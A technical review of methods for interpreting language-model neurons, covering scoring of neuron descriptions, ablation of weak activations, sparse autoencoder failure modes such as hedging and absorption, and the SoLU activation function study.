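Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, measured both kinds of error in GPT-2 XL. They chose 300 neurons whose GPT-4 descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in the correlation test of Bills and others. To check whether a neuron stayed silent on text that fitted its description, they had GPT-3.5 list fitting words and put them in sentences. To check whether it fired on text that didn't fit, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each string fitted the description.

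The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that matched their descriptions, and only 50% of the inputs that activated a neuron matched its description. The average F1 was 0.56. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

These descriptions were supposedly among the best available, so the result is a strong reason to be cautious about high scores. However, Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. Some of the unexpected activations may have been tiny and unrelated to each other, so the 50% figure doesn't mean that half of the neurons' total activation was unexplained.

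The activation threshold can determine whether a label seems complete. In the earlier example of a million tokens, feature A activates the neuron at 5 on 1,000 tokens, and feature B activates it at 0.5 on 20,000. If every activation above zero counts, the label "A" covers 4.8% of the active tokens and has an F1 of 0.09. With a threshold of 1, the same label has an F1 of 1. Reporting F1 at several thresholds would make the missing feature obvious.

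Some measures can't detect a missing feature at any threshold. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures by damaging correct labels. They deleted half of the positive labels at random, which made the description too narrow, or added an equal number of false ones, which made it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases, but only correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve passed.

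A description that omits a second feature is too narrow. Tests that generate text from a description and check whether it activates the neuron tend to miss this, because they don't cover other text that activates the neuron. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reports that its generation test favours slightly narrow descriptions, while tests that sort existing text favour slightly broad ones. PRISM's score and ROTATE's faithfulness test both rely on generated text, so neither can show that a set of descriptions is complete.

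Generated text is better at exposing a description that is simply wrong. In *SAEExplainer* (2026), one learned feature had a published label about web development instructions, but text written from that label didn't activate it at all. The feature responded to something much narrower, the Dart programming language. Another feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs" but actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

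A measure can pass both of Oikarinen and colleagues' tests and still change little when a description omits a weak feature. They removed labels from strong and weak activations alike, whereas omitting B removes labels only from weak ones and, in the example, still leaves a correlation of 0.91. A good solution is to remove all text with A and score the description of B on what remains. In the ideal example, "B" would then have a correlation of 1, and "A" would predict no activation.

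### How reliable are automated scores?

In recent tests, descriptions of neurons predicted their activations only weakly. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, re-examined GPT-4's descriptions of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. GPT-4's predictions from these descriptions had an average correlation of 0.160 with the real activations. Jev, a newer commercial model, reached 0.197, or about 4% of the variance. Jev's score fell to 0.017 when Chen shuffled the descriptions among the neurons, so the descriptions do contain information about the neurons they were written for.

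Knowing only each passage's average activation, and nothing about individual tokens, would give a correlation of 0.288. The passages were the same mixture of top examples and random text that Bills and others used, so just telling the two apart is enough to raise the correlation.

Chen also found a problem with "fuzzing", a test in which a language model reads a description and judges whether marked tokens fit it. On 500 learned features from GPT-2 small, the language models had a balanced accuracy of 0.838, where 0.5 is chance. But the test software had marked more tokens in the wrong examples than in the right ones. A rule that ignored the description and just counted marked tokens therefore scored 0.969, though it needed to know how many marks the wrong examples had. Removing this clue hardly changed the accuracy of the one original scorer that Chen could rerun, so that model probably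 wasn't using it. Even so, a high fuzzing score is weak evidence for a description unless shuffled descriptions score much lower.

Scores for single features also depend heavily on which examples are used. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 learned features in each of two models, then repeated the scoring with different random examples from the same text. Stable differences between features explained essentially none of the variation in correlation test scores. They explained 18% of the variation in one model and 7% in the other for detection, in which a language model sorts whole snippets into activating and non-activating.

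Averages over all features were steadier. In the smaller model, mean detection scores stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four kinds of text (0.5 is chance). An average over hundreds of features can therefore be informative even when the score for any one of them is mostly luck. A single automated score is not enough to accept or reject a secondary feature, and repeating the test with several samples is an easy precaution.

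### Does the model use the weak response?

A neuron may respond reliably to B even if nothing later in the model depends on that response. To find out, one can remove only the weak activations and measure what happens to the model's predictions:

1. Collect ordinary text that contains B but not A, and similar text that contains neither.
2. Run the model and record the loss on every token.
3. Run it again, but set the neuron to zero whenever its activation is in the low band, for instance between 0.25 and 0.75.
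4. Compare the two losses token by token. Include tokens that come after B, since attention can carry information forward.

This test applies the range erasure of Haider and colleagues to one band of one neuron. It checks whether the model's predictions depend on the neuron's activity in that band, whereas the channel ablations that Avrahamy and colleagues performed on gate vectors showed only what activates a neuron.

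Removing a secondary response will probably have a small effect. Even removing the entire French neuron barely raised the loss on French text in the larger model that Gurnee and colleagues tested, and a secondary response is weaker still. Suppose the removal raises the loss by an average of 0.0005 nats (the unit of loss when computed with natural logarithms), with a standard deviation of 0.02 across tokens. The test would then need 6,400 tokens for the average increase to be two standard errors above zero.

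Tests that look for a changed answer are too coarse to show whether a suspected second feature is real. Huang and colleagues replaced neurons' values with those from other prompts, such as "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, neurons chosen using GPT-4's descriptions did no better than random ones, and they found no task where changing a single neuron was enough to change the answer that way.

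A random control matters as well. Ait Hou and Hwa replaced the activations of 142 GPT-2 neurons with their averages and measured perplexity on sentences that used either of two senses of a word:

| Neurons removed | Change on first sense | Change on second sense |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for the first sense | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for the second sense | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Indifferent to sense | −0.07 | +0.17 |
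| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The increase of 2.62 is convincing. The change of 0.55 is less convincing because removing random neurons changed the perplexity by a similar amount in the other direction. A suitable control for one neuron's weak response is to subtract a random vector of the same length from the residual stream at the same tokens.

### Could the weak response be interference?

The French neuron could respond to formulas and still have only one feature, if the response is interference. A formula would then activate the neuron weakly, falsely indicating French, and later layers can suppress such weak signals with negative biases, as *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) notes. For example, if a later neuron computes $\text{ReLU}(h-1)$ from the French neuron's activation $h$, French text with $h = 5$ gives 4, and a formula with $h = 0.5$ gives 0.

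This works only if the later neuron receives no other input indicating a formula. If other neurons add 0.7 to its input, the total becomes $0.5+0.7-1=0.2$, and the later neuron fires. It would not fire without the French neuron's contribution. Whether the same weak activation affects the later neuron can therefore depend on the context.

A weight's small size isn't enough to show that it is interference. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied the weights that connect features in small networks and classified each weight by how removing it changes the loss. In their more realistic network, useful weights and interference weights overlapped in size. In their simpler one, the useful weights matched across two networks trained from different random seeds, but the interference weights didn't. They describe these results as very preliminary.

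*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* reports the same problem in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output token promoted "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training data. The weight was harmful, but it affected the predictions about a thousand times less than the most effective weights from "IN", because other parts of the model outweighed it.

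The study measures separately how much a weight changes the predictions and whether the change makes them better or worse. The same two measurements help to interpret the removal of a neuron's weak activations on B text:

| Change in predictions | Change in loss | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Later layers ignore the response, or other neurons make up for its loss |
| Clear | Rises | The model uses the response |
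| Clear | Falls | The response is harmful interference |
| Clear | None on average | The response helps on some tokens and hurts on others |

Removing interference weights can lower a network's loss, as *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) reports for a toy network of the kind that Olah and colleagues designed.

Looking at which predictions change also helps. If removing the weak response makes French words less likely after a formula, the response was acting as a false French signal. If removing it makes words such as "solution" or "reagent" less likely, the response was acting as a chemistry signal.

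Interference can be useful to the model. If a "Christmas" neuron responded to "December" because of the kind of helpful overlap that Prieto and colleagues found, a description that mentions only Christmas would leave out something the model uses, even though the response comes from interference. This kind of interference helps only when the usual correlations hold, so the loss test needs ordinary text rather than sentences written to cross A and B, which break those correlations by design.

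If removing the French neuron's weak response to B changes nothing, later layers may ignore that response, or other neurons may duplicate it. To tell which, one can remove the responses to B from the other neurons that carry it, then compare the loss with and without the French neuron's response to B. A difference that appears only now would point to duplication. If there is still no difference, the interference explanation becomes much stronger. The test requires knowing which other neurons respond to B, and there may be hundreds.

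## Finding features spread over many neurons with sparse autoencoders

An SAE trained on the MLP's hidden activations can help find the other neurons that respond to chemical formulas. Each direction it learns has one entry per neuron, so a direction for formulas would show how much formulas change each neuron's activation, including the French neuron's. Many published SAEs don't work for this because they are trained on the residual stream, whose coordinates are not neurons.

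### How an SAE works

Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from the 512-neuron layer of their one-layer model. For each vector $h$, an SAE does the following:

1. The encoder calculates a strength for every learned feature, $f=\text{ReLU}(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e)$. In the SAE they studied most closely, $f$ has 4,096 entries, eight for every neuron.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, $\hat h=b_d+\sum_j f_j\,d_j$, where each $d_j$ has length one.
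3. The loss combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty on the total strength:

$$L=\|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j.$$

Training adjusts both matrices and both biases to reduce this loss. With 4,096 directions and 512 neurons, many combinations of features would give the same vector, and the penalty favours those in which few features are active. The directions need a fixed length because otherwise training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

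Newer SAEs often control sparsity directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ largest strengths on each token, and BatchTopK applies the same limit on average over a batch of tokens. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero if it falls below a learned threshold.

More powerful algorithms exist for this kind of problem, but Bricken and colleagues preferred the SAE partly because a stronger method might extract features that the model itself cannot. An SAE's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so its ability to extract features should be similar to the model's.

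### Why many weak responses add up

Suppose a feature adds 0.5 to each of 100 neurons, and everything else in the text makes each neuron vary with a standard deviation of 1. In any one neuron the feature is hard to see. Its direction has 100 entries of 0.1, so reading along that direction gives

$$100\times 0.1\times 0.5=5.$$

If the other variation is independent from neuron to neuron, its standard deviation along the same direction is $\sqrt{100\times 0.1^2}=1$. The feature therefore shifts a single neuron by half a standard deviation and the combination by five. This advantage grows with the square root of the number of neurons, but it is smaller in practice because other features also move several neurons at once, so their effects don't average out as well.

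The decoder's sum also works in reverse, for a single neuron $i$:

$$h_i\approx b_{d,i}+\sum_j f_j\,d_{j,i}.$$

If a formula feature has a strength of 5 and an entry of 0.1 for the French neuron, it adds 0.5 to that neuron. Ranking the learned features by the size of this contribution, $f_j\,d_{j,i}$, over a large body of text gives a list of candidate secondary features, including ones that never appear in the neuron's top examples.

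The list contains only candidates, because training barely penalizes errors in small entries. If the SAE set this entry to zero, the squared error would rise by $0.5^2=0.25$, which is 1% of the feature's squared strength of 25, so the error in the entry could easily be as large as the entry itself.

### The Arabic script feature

Bricken and colleagues found an Arabic script feature with sizeable weights on 27 neurons, yet Arabic hardly appears in any neuron's top examples. Arabic is about 600 times as common among the tokens that activate the feature as in the training text. Over about 40 million tokens, the neuron that correlated best with the feature responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was a small part. Bricken and colleagues consider it sensible that features for different languages share neurons, because text is rarely in two languages at once.

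They also tested whether the model uses the direction. When they subtracted the feature's contribution from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic characters. The SAE is trained only on the activations, not the model's predictions, so this is good evidence that the feature is more than a pattern in the data. They then trained a second language model from different random weights and trained a new SAE on its activations. One of the new SAE's features had a correlation of 0.91 with the original Arabic feature.

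The feature doesn't cover all Arabic text. In five of the examples, it did not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a different Arabic feature was active instead. Bricken and colleagues picked this feature because a script is easy to recognise with a formula, so it may be cleaner than most.

Even so, the Arabic feature, like a neuron, is less specific when it activates weakly. Only a quarter of the tokens that barely activate it are Arabic, compared with nearly all of those that activate it strongly. The matching feature in the second model was more specific at activations between 0 and 1, so at least some of the unexplained activity in the first probably comes from that model or its SAE rather than from how such models generally represent Arabic.

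### Hedging: when the SAE has too few features

An SAE can create a secondary feature that is not in the model. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, demonstrated this with two perpendicular features of equal strength and an SAE that had room for only one learned feature. Feature 1 was present in 25% of inputs. They varied how often feature 2 appeared with it and without it:

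| Feature 2 when feature 1 is present | Feature 2 when feature 1 is absent | Learned direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | Feature 1 alone |
| 20% | Never | Feature 1, plus about a quarter as much of feature 2 |
| 20% | 10% | Feature 1 plus some of feature 2, or feature 1 alone if the sparsity penalty is high |
| 10% | 20% | Feature 1 minus some of feature 2 |

They call this mixing "feature hedging". The size of the mixture in the second row follows from a short calculation. If the encoder and decoder use the same direction, with no biases or penalty, the best direction is the leading eigenvector of

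$$\begin{pmatrix}0.25&0.05\\0.05&0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

The diagonal entries are the frequencies of the two features, and the off-diagonal entries are how often both occur together. The eigenvector is proportional to (1, 0.236), which agrees with the experiment. A direction for feature 1 alone has an average squared error of 0.05, and the mixed direction lowers this to 0.038. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't help here, because feature 2 occurs only when the learned feature is already active.

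Language models presumably have more features than any SAE has room for, and most of those features are correlated with others. To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 learned features to existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and continued training. If the old directions had contained traces of the new features, they should now lose them. The old directions shifted more along the new ones than along random ones, at every SAE size from 128 to 65,536 learned features. The researchers also added a single feature to one SAE, and it came to respond to links to CSS files in web pages. The existing feature whose direction lost the most of the new one responded to "rel", an HTML attribute that appears in those links.

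The shift was much larger in small SAEs, as expected from hedging. The small shift in the largest SAEs is weaker evidence of hedging. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so ordinary drift during training would also align more closely with the new features than with random directions.

Hedging also depends on how many learned features may be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated data from 50 known features, with 11 present on average. An SAE that allowed 11 active features recovered all 50 directions. An SAE that allowed only 5 mixed correlated features into every direction it learned. Its squared error was still lower than that of the true directions under the same limit (2.73 compared with 4.88), so choosing by reconstruction error would favor the mixed directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used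 SAEs allow too few active features, and suggest choosing the limit at which the learned directions overlap least.

Suppose the SAE's training text includes many French chemistry papers, and hedging adds a tenth of the French direction to the formula direction. If French has an entry of 0.9 for the French neuron, formulas will appear to have an entry of about 0.09, even if no formula has ever activated the neuron.

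### Absorption: when one feature implies another

A larger SAE reduces hedging but makes another error, absorption, more common. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a learned feature in Gemma-2-2B that detected tokens beginning with "S" with an F1 of 0.81. The feature did not activate on the token "short", although the model can spell that word. A separate feature for "short" activated instead.

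The "short" feature carried the missing information. Its direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction that a trained classifier used to detect an initial "S". This was about a fifth of the main feature's similarity, but the "short" feature was about five times as strong on that token, so the two features' effects were similar in size. Removing the "short" feature made the model much worse at naming the first letter, but removing it had no significant effect after the researchers took the initial-"S" component out of its direction.

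They call this absorption, and the sparsity penalty explains it. "Short" always begins with "S", so both features are always present on that token. If each has a strength of 1 and their directions are perpendicular, representing them separately gives a penalty proportional to $1+1=2$. A single learned feature along their sum needs a strength of only $\sqrt2\approx 1.41$. Both solutions reconstruct the token perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty.

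| | Hedging | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error | Sparsity penalty or limit |
| Condition | Two correlated features, only one of which has a learned feature | One feature always implies the other, and both have learned features |
| More severe in | Smaller SAEs | Larger and sparser SAEs |
| What a reader sees | Traces of a correlated feature | A feature that is silent where it should be active |

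Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, all trained on the residual stream. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found no sign of it in SAEs trained on MLP outputs, but they warn that the test may not suit such SAEs. The Arabic feature doesn't activate on "al-", which looks like absorption in an SAE trained on neurons, although nobody has checked whether the feature for "al-" contains the general Arabic direction.

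Absorption can make a neuron appear to have more features than it does. Suppose a neuron responds only to French text, and a learned feature for the word "bonjour" has absorbed the French direction. The neuron then has positive entries for both French and "bonjour", so a simple count would give it two features. Reading the text that activates the "bonjour" feature is usually enough to catch this, because all of it is French.

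Trying to fix one problem can worsen the other. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activations from its first few learned features alone, from a larger group that includes them, and so on. This discourages absorption, but the first groups act as very small SAEs and so hedge more. *Feature Hedging* reports better results on several tests when each group's loss counted about three quarters as much as the next larger group's, although both problems remained. *C²R* (2026) proposes an extra penalty for spreading one feature over several learned ones.

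Real training may also differ from the theory. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), none of 200 SAEs trained on synthetic data merged features as the theory predicts, and none recovered all the features. The penalty calculation shows which solution has the lower loss, but training may not reach it.

### Do the same features return after retraining?

SAEs trained on the same model from different random weights learn partly different features, which suggests that an SAE does not simply uncover the model's own features. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of two such SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder vectors. By this standard, only 42% of features were shared between SAEs for Pythia 160M, and 30% between larger SAEs for Llama 3 8B. Across nine SAEs for the Pythia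 model, about 35% of the features in each had no match in any other.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to describe. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 in a detection test, but its cosine similarity with its partner in the other SAE was only 0.10. A clear description is therefore weak evidence that another SAE will learn the same feature.

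Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They report an average cosine of about 0.80 between matched decoder directions for TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M. They had chosen the settings that gave the most consistent features, and an average of 0.80 still allows for many poor matches. Common features did best:

| Activations per million tokens | Features | Average cosine |
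|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| More than 26,700 | 33 | 0.96 |

A rare secondary feature, which random text samples already tend to miss, is also the kind that an SAE recovers least reliably.

Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than the original design, which uses ReLU and a sparsity penalty, but Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. One likely reason is that the original design had many almost inactive features in Song and colleagues' experiments, and those matched badly.

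*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far, compared 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2's residual stream that differed only in their initial weights. A feature counted as recurring in another SAE if at least one of that SAE's decoder directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. About 52% of features recurred in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, recurring in at most 5%. About 8% were still unstable when training was extended to 10 billion tokens. ReLU SAEs had almost no unstable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately.

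Removing the unstable features damaged the model much less than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many to make up for their lower frequency. Descriptions of the unstable features were also more often about fragments of words. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of them, compared with 11% for stable features.

Unstable features are not necessarily noise, however. As a group, they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their SAEs recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a learned feature from the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the other runs. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane about equally well, and each SAE settled on its own. An unstable feature can therefore be an arbitrary division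 of something real. (When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, most of the stable features disappeared.)

The features an SAE finds also depend on how much data it is trained on. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared BatchTopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. By Paulo and Belrose's standard, 2% of features matched with 5 million tokens, 17% with 25 million and 29% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to that of the SAE trained on 500 million. Extra data did not reliably reduce absorption.

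### Are the learned features the model's own?

These results are a strong reason not to treat a single SAE's features as an inventory of the model. Paulo and Belrose call these features a "pragmatically useful decomposition". Song and colleagues argue that researchers can make the features much more consistent and should report how consistent they are.

A feature that returns in every SAE can still be wrong. It is unlikely to be an accident of the SAE's starting weights, but it could result from hedging or absorption, which lower the loss, so retraining with the same settings should tend to reproduce them. In *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE that allowed slightly too few active features drifted away from the true directions even when its training started from them. Finding the same feature in two separately trained language models, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic, is better evidence that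 it comes from the language model's training, but the two SAEs could still share an error.

The usual tests of recurrence are also too coarse for a secondary feature of one neuron. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Suppose two SAEs learn the same direction for chemical formulas, except that the entry for the French neuron is 0.1 in one and zero in the other. The cosine between the two directions is about 0.995, so every study above would count them as the same feature, even though only one of them implies that the French neuron responds to formulas.

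It is therefore better to compare the entry itself across several SAEs with different starting weights and sizes. An entry that shrinks steadily as the SAE grows probably results from hedging. One that stays near 0.1 is a good candidate for the tests on new text, where a formula in an English sentence should raise the French neuron's activation by the predicted amount.

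## The SoLU activation function and the features it hides

An SAE searches for features spread over many neurons after a model is trained. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic tried to keep features from spreading in the first place. In *Softmax Linear Units*, they changed the activation function of the MLP layer so that a feature has a larger effect when it has a neuron to itself. In most of the models they trained, many more neurons then had a clear pattern in their top examples, and the models predicted text about as well as ordinary ones. But matching the performance of ordinary models took a second change, which probably let weaker features back in where they are harder to see.

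### Competition between neurons

In this section, $x$ is the list of values that reach the nonlinearity, one per neuron. The ordinary models in the study used GELU, which roughly multiplies each $x_i$ by $\text{sigmoid}(1.7x_i)$, a number between 0 and 1 that depends on that neuron alone. SoLU, short for softmax linear unit, uses the softmax function instead:

$$\text{SoLU}(x)=x\cdot\text{softmax}(x), \qquad \text{SoLU}(x)_i=x_i\,\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

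The softmax factors add up to 1 across the layer, so a neuron with a high value takes most of the total and leaves little for the others. The first three inputs below are the study's own examples:

| Input | Length | After SoLU | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | 5.8 | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) | 2.7 |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 2 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 |
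| (2, 2, 2, 2) | 4 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1 |

In the first row, the two large values suppress the two small ones. The inputs in the second and fourth rows have the same length, but the input concentrated on a single neuron produces an output almost four times as long as the other's. Training should therefore favour features that line up with neurons, because those features have more effect on the rest of the model.

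SoLU seemed to make neurons much more interpretable, but models with SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, a standard rescaling step, between SoLU and the output matrix, which brought performance back to that of ordinary models.

The researchers compared SoLU models that had this extra step with ordinary models of 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each SoLU model performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size. In most cases, the loss differed by at most about 0.01 nats, out of a total of 1.6 to 3. On tests of particular skills, the SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, but there was no overall trend. Training slowed by less than 1%. The researchers hadn't tuned any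 settings for SoLU, so they thought the comparison might understate its performance.

### How LayerNorm brings weak features back

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation. (It then applies a learned scale and shift to each coordinate, left out here.) For a layer of $n$ neurons, the result has length $\sqrt n$ however small the original numbers were. With four neurons, that length is 2:

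| Input | After SoLU | Length | After LayerNorm | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | 3.8 | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | 0.6 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |

SoLU makes the spread-out pattern six times shorter than the concentrated one. LayerNorm makes them equally long and, in this case, restores the exact pattern that went into SoLU. It could not restore the input (1, 1, 1, 1), because subtracting the average leaves only zeros. A spread-out feature therefore has to affect some neurons more than others to be recovered, which is hardly a restriction in a layer with thousands of neurons.

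The algebra leads to a stronger conclusion. The softmax denominator is a single positive number shared by the whole layer, and LayerNorm cancels any such factor:

$$\text{LN}(\text{SoLU}(x))=\text{LN}\left(\frac{x\,e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right)=\text{LN}(x\,e^{x}).$$

A SoLU model with the extra LayerNorm therefore computes the same function as one in which each neuron separately applies $xe^x$ before the LayerNorm. The denominator changes only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones Elhage and colleagues tried to interpret.

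Some pressure to represent features with single neurons remains. The function $xe^x$ rises steeply, from 14.8 at $x=2$ to 218 at $x=4$, so it amplifies strong inputs much more than weak ones. One very large value also increases the standard deviation, which shrinks the other values in the layer.

For a larger example, suppose the French neuron belongs to a layer of 1,000 neurons. On a French token, its input is 8 and every other neuron's input is 0. On a chemical formula, the French neuron and nine others have an input of 4, and the rest have 0.

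| Value of the French neuron | French token | Formula | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| After SoLU | 5.99 | 0.14 | 42 |
| After LayerNorm | 31.6 | 9.9 | 3.2 |

Dividing the neuron's range after SoLU into eleven equal bands puts the formulas in the lowest one, where they are easy to dismiss as noise. After the LayerNorm, however, the response to formulas that reaches the output matrix is almost a third as strong as the response to French. A description of a neuron should therefore be tested against the values after the LayerNorm, both in SoLU models and in any other design that normalises at this point.

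Elhage and colleagues suggested that SoLU creates two tiers of features. Those aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and the others have a large effect only when no aligned feature is active. The two four-neuron inputs show how this could work. Their sum is (5, 1, −1, −1), which becomes about (1.73, −0.57, −0.58, −0.58) after SoLU and LayerNorm, almost the same as the result for the aligned feature alone. The second and third neurons now differ by only 0.01, compared with 2 when the spread-out feature was on its own. A search for hidden features in a SoLU model should therefore include plenty of text on which no neuron is strongly active.

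### The blinded test

To measure interpretability, Elhage and colleagues took 60 random neurons from the SoLU model and 60 from the ordinary model at each of five sizes. They added 60 from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. The evaluators, all authors on the paper, didn't know which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they typically saw 20 text snippets that activated it strongly, with shades of red marking activation strength. They had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

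| Model | Ordinary | SoLU with LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% interpretable | About 60% interpretable |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

With 60 neurons per model, the standard error of the difference between two such percentages is about 9 points, so a gap of roughly 25 points that recurs at four model sizes is convincing. The gap at 64 layers is 25 neurons versus 20, which could easily be chance.

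The researchers suggested that the result was weaker because neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. This fits their impression of the 64-layer model, but it doesn't explain why the ordinary neurons were about as easy to interpret at that size as at other sizes. They also considered that something about very deep models might weaken SoLU's effect.

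The 16-layer model with only the extra LayerNorm scored about halfway between the other two. LayerNorm alone may therefore account for part of the improvement, perhaps because dividing by the standard deviation makes neurons compete. A sample of 60 neurons from one model is too small to tell how large that part is.

The evaluators also disagreed about ordinary neurons. All three judged about 60% of SoLU neurons interpretable, but two of them judged about 40% of ordinary neurons interpretable and the third judged 20%. It became clear after the unblinding that the third evaluator had a stricter standard and was less willing to ignore weak activations.

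Elhage and colleagues noted that SoLU's benefit might therefore be larger under a stricter definition, though they hesitated to conclude much from this. The result also has a less favourable reading, because the evaluators saw activations from before the LayerNorm, where SoLU had already shrunk the weak ones. Someone who objects to stray weak activations would then find less to criticise in a SoLU neuron, even if it had just as many features. Repeating the test with activations from after the LayerNorm would show how much of the gap depends on where the activations were measured.

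The paper now carries a caveat expressing more pessimism about the measure. The original hope was that a neuron with one meaning at high activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made this seem less likely, at least when researchers deliberately try to make strong activations monosemantic. Clear top examples can still suggest that a neuron represents one feature more strongly than others, but they are probably a poor guide for choosing between architectures. SoLU, for example, raises the score partly by making a neuron's other responses small.

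### What the clearer neurons showed

Clear neurons can be useful even if they are incomplete. Despite considerable effort, Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layers of ordinary models, but they easily understood many first-layer neurons in SoLU models. These early neurons often assemble tokens into words. One fires on "ing" when it completes "Trending". Three others fire on "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans respectively, and none fires on the English word.

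Neurons near the output often do the reverse and break a word into tokens. One fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model write "stragglers". Middle layers have more abstract neurons, including one that appears to fire on a number only when it refers to a number of people.

The one-layer model allowed a better check, because its neurons affect the output scores directly. A neuron that fires on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits, also raised the scores of mixed-case fragments and lowered those of common English words. This supports the description of what the neuron mainly does. But the output weights are the same whatever activates the neuron, so checking them can't rule out that it also fires on something else.

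The researchers didn't investigate most of these neurons in depth and said they weren't very confident in their interpretations. The examples do show that SoLU models contain neurons with a recognisable primary feature.

### The "left" and "right" neuron

Elhage and colleagues looked for hidden features by collecting examples from different activation levels for a variety of neurons, before and after the LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples appeared not to fit the neuron's apparent meaning after the LayerNorm than before it. The difference was greatest at low activations.

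One of the researchers more systematically examined a single neuron that responds to the words "left" and "right", especially when they describe parts of the body. He sorted about a thousand examples from before and after the LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. At low activations, the examples from after the LayerNorm were much more likely not to fit. The researchers admitted that the test was informal and unblinded, so the result might be biased, but they thought the effect was so striking that it had to be real.

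We would expect this pattern if SoLU shrinks secondary features and LayerNorm restores them. In the French neuron example, the neuron's activation on formulas would rise from near zero to about a third of its maximum.

However, LayerNorm would also enlarge noise. If a token activates no neuron strongly and leaves only random values of around 0.01 in the layer, dividing by their standard deviation turns them into values of around 1. The neuron could then have many weak activations on unrelated text without having a second feature. Unrelated examples in a low band are evidence of a second feature only if they have something in common, and this test sorted them only by whether they fitted the description.

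### Did superposition restore the performance?

The study's other evidence for hidden features is that performance recovers when LayerNorm is added. SoLU alone discourages superposition and makes the model perform worse, while LayerNorm allows superposition again. Elhage and colleagues called this the first real, though circumstantial, evidence favoring superposition over other explanations of polysemantic neurons.

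The main alternative explanation is that LayerNorm simply made training easier. The researchers originally added it for this reason, expecting it to fix the scale of the activations, but they came to believe that superposition accounted for at least part of the improvement.

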